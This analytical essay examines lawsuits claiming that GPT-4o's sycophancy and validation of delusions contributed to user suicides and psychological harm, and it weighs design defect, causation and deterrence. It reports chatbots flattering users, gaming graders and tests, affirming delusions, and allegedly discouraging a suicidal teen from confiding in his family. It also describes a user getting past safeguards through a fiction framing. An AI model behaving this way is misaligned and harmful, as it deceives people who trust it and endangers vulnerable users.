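By the time OpenAI launched GPT-4o, researchers had linked sycophancy to the way companies train chatbots. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which companies train to predict what people will like and then use to reward chatbots. These models often scored convincing sycophantic answers above more accurate ones. In November 2024, five months before OpenAI's update, Williams and colleagues warned specifically about training on thumbs-up ratings.

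The kind of harm matters too, because a company might foresee flattery without foreseeing that users would lose touch with reality. But in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the senders said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Although these emails came from delighted customers and didn't look like safety complaints, receiving so many was at least a reason to investigate.

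OpenAI's automated tests of the April update covered math, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, though the company also checked answers about suicide and health. It used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI therefore tested much more for misuse than for harm to users who trusted the model.

Asking trial users whether they liked the update was a poor way to catch flattery, because a flattering model is likely to score well.

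OpenAI's account, in which the expert testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, may be incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, in an investigation reprinted in Khaleej Times, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. If that happened before the launch, as the article suggests, OpenAI noticed the problem and tolerated it, and a plaintiff's lawyer will want the channel's messages as evidence.

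Four employees also said that trial users were more likely to come back to the new version daily. A company that picks the version people return to most can end up with much the same product as one that rewards return visits in training.

A company might run the standard tests and still miss the problem. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative models, which often scored no worse than before training. Adding safety data improved the models' scores without doing much to stop the harmful behavior. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to please graders may also behave well because it is being tested. These findings help a company that tested carefully and found nothing, but they help much less if the company never tried the kind of conversation that went wrong.

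Many of the alleged conversations went on for months. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

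OpenAI said it had learned this "over time". The timing could matter a great deal to the Raines, whose son died in April 2025. The company could hardly say it didn't know in a suit over a death after August 2025.

Outside researchers have since measured the effect. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used chat logs from 18 people who said they had suffered psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. The researchers took short excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, had other models write the next reply, and used another model to judge the replies. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the reply failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. With 350 earlier messages added before the excerpt, the figure rose to 41.1%.

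The judging model agreed with human labels only 78% of the time, so small differences mean little. But the basic method is simple, and OpenAI could have used it in 2024. The company had far more long conversations than any outside researcher and could have replayed some of them, with users' permission, to each new model.

### Was a safer version practicable?

Anyone hurt during the few days of the April update can point to an obvious safer version, the one OpenAI had just replaced, which took around 24 hours to restore. Most of the plaintiffs can't use this argument because they blame GPT-4o as it was before or after those days.

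Fortune (2025) reported after the withdrawal that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy. Targeted changes might help a little, but fully addressing the problem would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. That difficulty is a good answer to a demand for a chatbot that never flatters, but a plaintiff only has to show that a practicable change would have made the injury less likely.

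Some newer models do much better. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, had a researcher play Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They gave five models none, some or all of Lee's 116-turn conversation with a chatbot, then sent each the same worrying messages. People rated the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

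GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 2.12 with the full conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.26 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant 0.12, and both responded more safely as the conversation got longer. Long conversations therefore don't have to weaken a model's safeguards. Nicholls and colleagues call the reinforcement of delusions a "preventable alignment failure".

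Martin's lawyers would be interested in how GPT-4o replied when Lee suggested stopping his psychiatric medication. It recommended talking to the prescriber, but it also accepted that mood stabilizers dulled his perception of the simulation and proposed that he keep a log of what he perceived without them.

Behavior that was preventable when Nicholls and colleagues ran their tests in December 2025 may not have been preventable early that year. They created Lee's conversation in September 2025 with GPT-5 Instant, which took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. In August, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. GPT-5 may have improved that much, but it was evidently not yet the safer chatbot that a plaintiff would want to show a jury.

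Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary man who gradually becomes psychotic. Four psychology students judged when each model began to treat his messages as a possible mental health problem. The researchers also counted the days on which each model advised him to take a break from chatbots.

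| Model | Released | First recognized a possible problem | Days it advised a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Day 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Day 5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | November 2025 | Day 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Day 22 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | Day 26 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Never | 0 |

All the models that recognized the problem within two weeks came out in the fall of 2025. The study tested each model in only one conversation, so a model's exact rank means little. But the overall pattern helps OpenAI, because someone harmed in the spring of 2025 couldn't use this study to show that a competitor was already selling a much safer chatbot.

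Moore and colleagues offer that person better evidence. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was already selling when it launched GPT-4o, showed delusion-related behavior in 32.3% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. Its rate of sycophancy was also lower, at about 21% compared with 35.5%. A company that replaces a product with one that is worse in this respect can't easily claim that nobody knew how to do better. But GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm or violence in only 13.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for the much newer GPT-5.4, so it would have been an improvement for some users but perhaps not for a suicidal one.

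Both sides could accuse this study of bias. Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, helped the researchers find participants, and OpenAI helped pay for the work.

A company can also add a safeguard without retraining the model. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with distressed users, in matched pairs where only one user was also delusional. During the most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed users toward help in 37.2% of its replies to those who were not delusional, but in only 8.3% of its replies to those who were. When the researchers had the model assess the user's distress before replying, it almost always recognized it, so a failure to detect distress doesn't fully explain the low rate.

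Having a model check for delusional beliefs and write itself advice on how to respond worked better than having it assess distress first, which did not make the four open models tested less likely to confirm delusions. Two of the four came out in 2024, so a company could have tried this check before any of the deaths in the 2025 suits. But one model wrongly found delusions in 62% of the messages from users who were distressed but not delusional, and another missed 80% of real delusions. A much larger company with better models could presumably have built a more accurate check, though a plaintiff would need an expert to testify to that.

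Safer models can be less pleasant or useful. Sterna and colleagues thought Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the imaginary man as ill too soon, and Aquilina and colleagues found Haiku more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 confirmed delusions about as rarely as Haiku did, so by 2026 a company could make a model that was both kind and safe.

### What a jury may hear about later fixes

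The plaintiffs will want to tell juries how much OpenAI has since improved ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. OpenAI later gave its models short summaries of earlier warning signs, which made responses safer without noticeably affecting how much users liked ordinary chats. Such a change sounds like a reasonable alternative design.

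US courts often keep such evidence from the jury, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix a dangerous product. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. She can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. If OpenAI tells a federal jury that nobody could have made GPT-4o safer, the plaintiff may be able to use the 65–80% figure in response.

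California is more generous to plaintiffs. Its Evidence Code has a similar rule for negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The manufacturer had switched from an aluminum gearbox to an iron one after an accident. The court thought a mass producer would fix a dangerous product anyway, since leaving it alone would lead to more injuries and lawsuits.

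In the two suits over Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother, the state jury might therefore hear about OpenAI's later fixes when considering strict liability, while the federal jury might not. This difference gives OpenAI another reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service. If it wins that argument, the families lose their strict liability claims and, with them, their easiest way of getting the fixes into evidence.

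The federal rule covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's injury. The April 2025 rollback came after Adam Raine's death, so the rule could apply to it in his case, but not in the case of someone harmed that summer. The rule also generally doesn't cover changes made by other companies, so it wouldn't exclude evidence about Claude Opus 4.5. Many courts distinguish a fix from the investigation that led to it, and might admit OpenAI's explanation of what its tests had missed even if they excluded the rollback.

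A jury that hears about a later model still has to decide whether anyone could have built it earlier. If OpenAI made the improvement with methods it already had, that suggests it could have acted sooner. An improvement that depended on a new discovery would be very weak evidence of what the company could have done in 2024. OpenAI's training records would probably show how the improvement was made.

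### Validating a delusion

Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin allege that GPT-4o drew them into delusions. Suppose a jury in one of their cases had to decide whether the model's tendency to validate a delusion was part of its design.

The plaintiff could probably show that OpenAI's choices made the behavior more likely, but not yet which choices did. The experiments on warmth and user ratings give some support for the first point. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, which averaged 2.13 out of 3 for accepting delusional ideas as true. The tendency existed long before the April 2025 update, so she shouldn't base her case on that update. She would want to see how the model's behavior changed as OpenAI added or removed each reward.

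It would be easier to show that OpenAI could have known. OpenAI has acknowledged rare instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". A tester could have found some of these failures with a single message. When Nicholls and colleagues told the original GPT-4o, with no earlier conversation, that the user's reflection was a malevolent being, it accepted this and suggested calling a paranormal investigator.

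The date of the injury matters most when a plaintiff has to show that a safer alternative design existed. A plaintiff harmed in early 2025 would have to rely on GPT-4 Turbo's lower rates, on safeguards that worked imperfectly in later experiments, and on whatever her lawyers found in OpenAI's files. Someone harmed by GPT-4o at the end of that year would have a much stronger case. By then OpenAI had GPT-5.2 and was already moving some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so a jury could ask why it hadn't moved the plaintiff's.

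## Did the conversation cause the death or injury?

A jury could find that GPT-4o's design was defective and still rule for OpenAI. The families also have to prove that the defect caused the death or injury, and a suicide usually has several causes.

To decide causation, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether its link to the defect is close enough for liability.

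California juries decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It must be more than a trivial cause, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or the biggest. Conduct generally doesn't qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

The jury has to imagine what would have happened with a safer ChatGPT, rather than with no ChatGPT at all. If the Raines blame the lack of an alert to parents, the jury has to decide what the Raines would have done if they had received one. If they blame the flattery, the jury has to imagine the same months of conversation with a less agreeable chatbot, which is much harder.

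Martin would have trouble with this too. Before the chatbot replied, he had said he was going to stop taking lithium, so the company can argue that he had already decided. But suppose his sister had talked him out of it twice before. Then he could argue that she would have done so again if the chatbot hadn't told him that her worry was really about herself.

A plaintiff only has to show that the conversation more likely than not caused the death or injury. But suppose a safer reply would have saved 40 of every 100 people who died in a similar crisis. Without other evidence, each family could show only a 40% chance that a safer reply would have prevented the death, so all 100 could lose even though 40 of the deaths were preventable. California courts have refused, in medical cases, to award damages for losing a less-than-even chance of survival. The families therefore need evidence about the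 particular person who died.

### How courts have treated suicide

Courts traditionally held that a suicide breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death.

Courts made an exception when the defendant had caused a mental illness that left the person unable to resist the impulse to commit suicide. In *Fuller v. Preis* (1974), a surgeon unknowingly suffered a head injury in a car crash, developed seizures, and killed himself seven months later. New York's highest court held that a jury could find that the crash caused his suicide, and that an irresistible impulse need not be sudden.

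This exception might help Jonathan Gavalas's father, who alleges that Gemini convinced his son that it was a conscious superintelligence. The father would have to show that Gemini helped cause the delusion, since going along with an existing one might not be enough.

Another exception covers special relationships, such as the one between a hospital and its patient. The leading California case on the limits of this exception is *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), decided by the state's supreme court. Kenneth Nally, who was 24, had talked to the pastors of his church about his depression. In March 1979 he took an overdose and survived. At the hospital, he told two of the pastors that he was sorry he hadn't died. They told nobody, apparently assuming that the staff knew how unstable he was. He killed himself three weeks after the overdose. His parents argued that the pastors should have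 referred him to a psychiatrist.

The court held that the pastors had no duty to do so. It had previously imposed a duty to prevent suicide in cases where patients died in psychiatric wards, whose staff knew of the danger and controlled the patients' surroundings. The pastors had no such control, and the court said that foreseeing a suicide doesn't by itself create a duty to prevent it. It also called the connection between their conduct and Nally's death "tenuous at best". Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks, the pastors had arranged or encouraged many of those visits, and his parents had rejected advice to hospitalize him.

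*Nally* helps OpenAI, which had no custody of Adam Raine and can also point to ChatGPT's repeated advice to seek help. But the court was reluctant to extend liability to "voluntary, noncommercial" relationships or to judge religious teaching. OpenAI is a business, and according to the Raines' complaint, Adam had a paid subscription. The court also left open whether counselors who present themselves as professionals could be liable.

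The larger difference is that the case against the pastors came down to their failure to act, whereas the Raines say ChatGPT made Adam's situation worse. Someone with no duty to rescue a swimmer can still be liable for telling him that a dangerous current is safe.

Two justices in *Nally* thought the pastors did have a modest duty to recognize the limits of their competence and advise Nally to see a professional, because the church's counselors claimed to be able to treat severe depression. They still ruled for the church, finding that the pastors had met this duty and hadn't contributed to his death in any legally significant way. If a court applied the same duty to chatbots, OpenAI would say that ChatGPT met it more than a hundred times.

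Courts are stricter with people who do harm on purpose. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow alleged that a man's deliberate threats and accusations had driven her husband to suicide. A California appeals court let her sue if the threats were a substantial factor in his death. It didn't let the defendant argue that the suicide broke the legal link between the threats and the death, or that the husband had been careless.

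The families suing OpenAI can't easily use that rule, because nobody at the company was trying to hurt anyone. So OpenAI keeps defenses that a human bully wouldn't have.

Even so, OpenAI would struggle to argue that suicide was an unforeseeable result of ChatGPT's failures. The company trains the model to direct suicidal users to crisis lines because it knows some of them are in danger.

Some deaths don't involve suicide. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) describes a lawsuit over Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him to take a lethal combination of drugs. His parents say he trusted ChatGPT to help him experiment safely. He had once told his mother that it could see everything on the internet, so it "had to be right". If their account is true, they have good evidence that he relied on the advice, and OpenAI can't argue that he chose to die.

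### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

In its November 25, 2025, answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI said a full reading of the chats shows that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", Bloomberg Law reported. According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he first used it. The company also says ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025).

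OpenAI also argues that Adam repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Gizmodo reports that he allegedly broke rules that required him to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT and prohibited using it for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* lists Section 230 among the company's other defenses.

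Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts is probably OpenAI's strongest evidence that he might have died anyway. The Raines' own complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. He lived with those thoughts for some five years, then died after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. That timing suggests ChatGPT may have contributed, but it is weak evidence on its own because the risk of suicide also rises during the teenage years.

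Under a long-standing rule, a defendant who carelessly injures someone unusually fragile has to pay for the harm, even if a sturdier person would have been fine. An earlier vulnerability therefore isn't a defense in itself. Adam's history helps OpenAI only if it suggests that he would have died without ChatGPT's alleged encouragement, though OpenAI doesn't have to prove this because the Raines have the burden of proof. Fortune reports that some of the seven suits filed in November 2025 involve users with no earlier mental health problems, so OpenAI will have less evidence for this argument in those cases.

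### What the Raines find in the same transcripts

*Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) uses the conversations to argue that ChatGPT kept Adam away from people who could have helped. In late March 2025, after Adam had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about his pain. Minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to, adding, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

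The Raines' best support for causation may be that Adam described how someone might save him, and ChatGPT argued against it. Nobody can be sure that his family would have found the evidence in time, but a jury only has to decide whether they probably would have.

The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT offered to help write a suicide note and, on his last night, gave him technical feedback on his preparations. In that conversation, it mentioned that he had chosen a date in August. He died on April 11. If the conversation led him to act in April instead of August, it caused his death in April, and he lost four months in which someone might have helped him. OpenAI could reply that he had already made several attempts that spring, so the August date may not have meant much.

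Some of the Raines' figures are weak evidence of causation. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, while Adam mentioned it 213 times. But a chatbot's replies are often much longer than the messages they answer, and a reply that gives a suicide hotline number also mentions suicide. The number of messages flagged for self-harm rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. This could have happened because ChatGPT was making Adam worse, or because he was getting worse for other reasons and confided in ChatGPT more.

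OpenAI's count of 100 referrals also doesn't show whether the referrals helped. They may have, or Adam may have learned to ignore them because the conversation continued as before. According to Raine and Raine, when Adam sent messages saying he would die that night, ChatGPT gently suggested he seek help, then carried on talking.

The complaint also gives a different account of how Adam got past the safeguards. He did say he was building a character, but the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had just invited him to say if he was asking for a piece of writing. If the transcript supports this, it will be hard to blame him for inventing the excuse.

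OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The two sides seem to disagree more about how the messages affected Adam than about what they contain.

Other transcripts may contain clearer turning points. Zane Shamblin allegedly thought about postponing his suicide so he could attend his brother's graduation. ChatGPT replied that missing it "ain't failure. it's just timing", according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. A reply probably matters most when someone is hesitating. Michelle Carter's manslaughter conviction in Massachusetts depended on her telling her boyfriend to continue his suicide attempt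 after he became frightened and stopped.

### Dividing the blame

OpenAI says Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused the harm "in whole or in part", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Raines lose if the jury finds that his misuse was the whole cause, and the jury can reduce their damages if it finds that his misuse was only part of the cause.

Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each careless person a percentage of the blame. If it set the Raines' damages at $10 million and found Adam 30% responsible, they would receive $7 million. California also applies comparative fault to strict product liability. In Florida, a plaintiff who is more than half to blame usually can't recover anything for negligence.

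In its filing, OpenAI blames Adam's "failure to heed warnings" and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. A jury could therefore assign part of the blame to his parents. In California, each defendant pays only its own share of damages for losses such as a child's companionship, so OpenAI could owe much less if the parents are found partly at fault.

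The transcripts make it risky for OpenAI to argue that Adam Raine's family missed a sign. Adam allegedly told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts. OpenAI could cite his statement that he had tried to show his mother an injury and she hadn't said anything, but the Raines allege that ChatGPT had just advised him on how to hide the injury.

The law makes some allowance for age by having the jury compare a 16-year-old with a reasonably careful person of the same age, knowledge and experience. But it's strange to ask how a reasonably careful teenager acts when he wants to die. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, says OpenAI is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". That's an exaggeration, but OpenAI did know that teenagers confided in ChatGPT.

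Comparative fault is even harder to apply to someone in psychosis, who has lost touch with reality. In the suit Law360 describes, a California man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT deepened his delusions. A warning that chatbots make mistakes is little use to a man who thinks the chatbot has revealed a hidden truth to him. Courts disagree about how far mental illness excuses a plaintiff's carelessness. A jury might fairly blame him for something he did while well, such as ignoring his doctor's advice, but not for believing the delusion.

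Some courts don't allow this defense when the defendant's job was to prevent the self-harm. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself, because it had a duty to protect her from that. OpenAI would deny that it took on such a duty. But if a jury found ChatGPT defective for lacking a safeguard for suicidal users, it would be odd to reduce the damages because the user was suicidal.

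Malik reports that the company also relies on a clause saying that people use ChatGPT at their "sole risk". The clause probably won't help much, because courts rarely let the seller of a mass-market product avoid liability for physical injury through its terms, and California generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

### What figures about millions of users can show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, the first two figures come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people, according to the Australian Psychological Society.

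These are rough estimates. OpenAI warned that the categories overlap, that its methods may change, and that its system wrongly flags some people. For rare conditions, even a small error rate can greatly distort the estimate. If only 0.03% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system wrongly flagged another 0.04%, the total would still be 0.07%. The system also misses people who hide their distress or describe it indirectly.

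OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimates of distress. If the October percentages still held, about 1.35 million people a week would have shown signs of suicidal planning.

None of these figures shows that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. People who are already in distress may go to a chatbot because it's free and available at any hour. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require knowing how the same people would have fared without it.

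Even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, many deaths would follow its use by coincidence. If its 800 million weekly users die by suicide at roughly the worldwide rate, about 9 per 100,000 people a year, that would be 72,000 deaths a year. If one in twenty of those people had recently discussed suicide with ChatGPT, 3,600 deaths a year would follow such conversations, more than a hundred times the 33 coordinated suits that Focal News counted in December 2026.

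By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 additional deaths a year. That increase could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary changes in national statistics, as could a 1% decrease, which would save as many people.

Clinical research hasn't settled whether chatbot conversations cause such harm. In a four-week experiment with 981 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found in 2025 that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. A Danish team searched the records of tens of thousands of psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose chatbot use may have harmed them, often by worsening delusions. Such records can identify plausible cases, but they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

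Chatbots can also help. In a 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for therapy, people with depression improved more than those on a waiting list. The trial is limited evidence about ChatGPT, which OpenAI built for general use. Tests of chatbots' replies to questions about suicide, such as one reported by Fortune (2025), do not measure what happens to the people who read them.

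### Why one transcript can still be evidence

Coincidence explains why some people who die will have used ChatGPT, but not what ChatGPT said to a particular person or what he did next. Similarly, many people see a doctor in the weeks before a suicide, and usually the visit didn't cause it. But if one patient's record showed that the doctor had told him to hide his plans from his family, nobody would dismiss that advice as irrelevant because many other patients had seen doctors.

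The order of events matters a great deal. Charbel Habib says that "eudaimonia", a Greek word for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son Mathias's ChatGPT sessions. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes a message on the back of one of Mathias's paintings about how "the flourishing mind suffers". His use of the idea is evidence of influence if ChatGPT introduced it to him, but much weaker evidence if he brought it to ChatGPT. A full transcript with dates could probably show who raised it first, which a count of the words can't.

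Lawyers sue over the most disturbing conversations, so the transcripts in their lawsuits don't show how often ChatGPT harms people. This matters much less for a jury deciding a single case than for someone estimating the overall risk.

OpenAI could learn more about the overall risk by randomly giving two versions of ChatGPT to a million users each. At the October 2025 rate, about 1,500 people in each group would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If 1,800 people in one group did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The company would still have to check whether that version made people more suicidal or only more willing to talk about it, perhaps by following up with users who agreed to take part. Nobody could ethically run the test with a version already known to be dangerous, but a company could examine the records of past trials.

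To decide what happened to Adam, a jury would need his complete ChatGPT conversations, his other searches and messages, his medical history, and testimony from people who knew him. This evidence might show whether he got the same encouragement elsewhere, whether ChatGPT's replies changed his plans, and how close he came to telling someone. Experts could also send his messages to a safer model to show what it might have said to him, but the jury would still have to decide whether he would have listened.

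## What liability would lead AI developers to do

If the Raines win, OpenAI will have to compensate them for their son's death. Courts also award damages to deter companies from harming others. Deterrence works only if companies expect to pay for the harm they cause and making their chatbots safer is the cheapest way to avoid paying.

### A small model of deterrence

Economists describe a company's decision with a short formula. The company chooses the level of care, x, that makes this total as small as possible:

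C(x) + q·P(x)·L

C(x) is the cost of care at level x, including revenue lost when customers leave because a more careful chatbot is less fun. P(x) is the chance of harm at that level, L is the size of the loss, and q is the chance that the company has to pay for it. Someone bears the loss even when the company doesn't, so the best level of care for society as a whole minimizes C(x) + P(x)·L. This is the balance behind Learned Hand's formula.

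Suppose a chatbot has a million vulnerable users, and each death is a loss of $10 million. All the figures are invented.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Deaths a year | Expected loss | Company's total if it always pays (q = 1) | Company's total if it pays one time in five (q = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20 | $200 million | $200 million | $40 million |
| Basic | $15 million | 10 | $100 million | $115 million | $35 million |
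| Thorough | $30 million | 5 | $50 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| Extreme | $70 million | 3 | $30 million | $100 million | $76 million |

A company that has to pay for every death its chatbot causes will choose thorough care. If it pays for only one death in five, basic care is its cheapest option, and five more people die each year than under thorough care.

Going from basic to thorough care costs the company $15 million and prevents $50 million in losses, but saves it only $10 million in damages. If the company can adjust its care gradually, it stops where C′(x) = −q·P′(x)·L, which is where another dollar of care saves it a dollar in damages. When q is 0.2, the company will spend another dollar on care only if doing so prevents at least $5 of harm.

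For chatbots, q could easily be low. A family may never see the conversations, or may not find a lawyer. If a safer reply would have saved fewer than half the people in a similar crisis, every family might lose, which would make q zero.

The table assumes that the company can owe damages even if it was careful. A negligence rule might work better in this example. If juries accept thorough care as reasonable, a company that provides it owes nothing and spends $30 million, less than the $35 million total for basic care. But juries would have to recognize thorough care. And if q fell to 0.1, the company's cheapest choice would be no care, at an expected cost of $20 million.

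### Punitive damages and insurance

Punitive damages could make up for a low chance that a company has to pay for a death it caused. If compensation is $10 million per death, a company that pays for one death in five would have the right incentive if it also paid $40 million in punitive damages each time. But California reserves punitive damages for malice, oppression or fraud. The US Supreme Court also suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of more than four times the compensation might be close to the constitutional limit. A company that paid for only one death in twenty would need to pay punitive damages of nineteen times the compensation to have the right incentive.

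Insurance can weaken deterrence or preserve it. If the company pays a fixed premium and the insurer pays all the damages, care costs money and saves the company nothing. If the premium falls as the company takes more care, the incentive returns, and the insurer has a reason to inspect the company's safety work. But the insurer has to estimate P(x) to set such a premium.

Some insurers don't think they can insure the risks of generative AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Mosaic Insurance, which insures AI-enhanced software, won't cover the risks of models like ChatGPT and calls their outputs "a black box". Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from business policies. Two of them exclude claims for bodily injury, which would include a suicide. The insurer Berkley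 has a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these clauses. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that an insurer may get a regulator's approval for an exclusion but never apply it. Joe Lam, who helped write the three standard clauses, told Insurance Journal that without them, insurers might refuse to cover some businesses at all.

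An insurance exclusion may strengthen deterrence for a company as large as Google, because the company has to pay for the harm itself. A startup with $2 million would pay at most a fifth of a $10 million loss even if it lost every lawsuit, much as if q were 0.2. It would also have no insurer checking its work.

### Did the lawsuits make companies fix their chatbots?

The companies facing lawsuits have changed their products a good deal since late 2024.

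| Date | Change | What else had happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI moves to block sexual conversations with minors | Garcia sued the same day |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raines sued in August |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 and routes some sensitive conversations to safer models | Federal regulators had opened an inquiry into chatbots and children |
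| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | More families had sued, and California had passed SB 243 |
| January 2026 | OpenAI rolls out age prediction | Seven more suits in November; SB 243 took effect |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A judge had just coordinated twelve suits |
| April 2026 | Google adds a one-touch crisis panel to Gemini | Gavalas's father sued in March |
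| August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | California was considering Adam's Law |

The dates fit the theory that lawsuits make companies act, and so does a blog post OpenAI published on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued. OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more about users in distress after its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it not to wait. Those cases explain the timing of the post better than the timing of the safeguards. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out plans for the next 120 days, but it also said that the company had begun building features for families "earlier this year".

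Character.AI must also have started work on its first changes before Garcia filed her lawsuit, since eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that they came on the same day. The company may have known that the suit was coming. It may also have been responding to the boy's death or to reporters' questions about it.

Lawsuits, press coverage and new laws often come at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company attributed its ban partly to regulators' questions. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI credits advice from several groups, including the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were then reviewing the company's restructuring plan. Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* notes that Google's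 announcement of the crisis panel doesn't mention the Gavalas case.

There have also been so many lawsuits that nearly any change a developer made would come soon after one. The 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI average about one every two weeks since the Raines sued.

The retirement of GPT-4o is the hardest change to attribute to lawsuits. OpenAI withdrew the model when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, then brought it back for paying users, some of whom preferred its warmth. The company kept offering it for months while families blamed it for deaths. When OpenAI (2026) announced its retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Software developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. If fear of damages had driven the decision, OpenAI would probably have acted sooner. On the other hand, it began withdrawing the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days,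 before any of these families had sued.

Internal messages about why OpenAI made each change would be much better evidence than dates. Comparing companies would also help. The whole industry had warning from Garcia's suit in October 2024, but OpenAI did not launch parental controls until eleven months later, after a family had sued OpenAI itself. Companies may learn less from a lawsuit against a rival than from one against themselves, but this is only one example.

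### Do chatbots now refuse people who need help?

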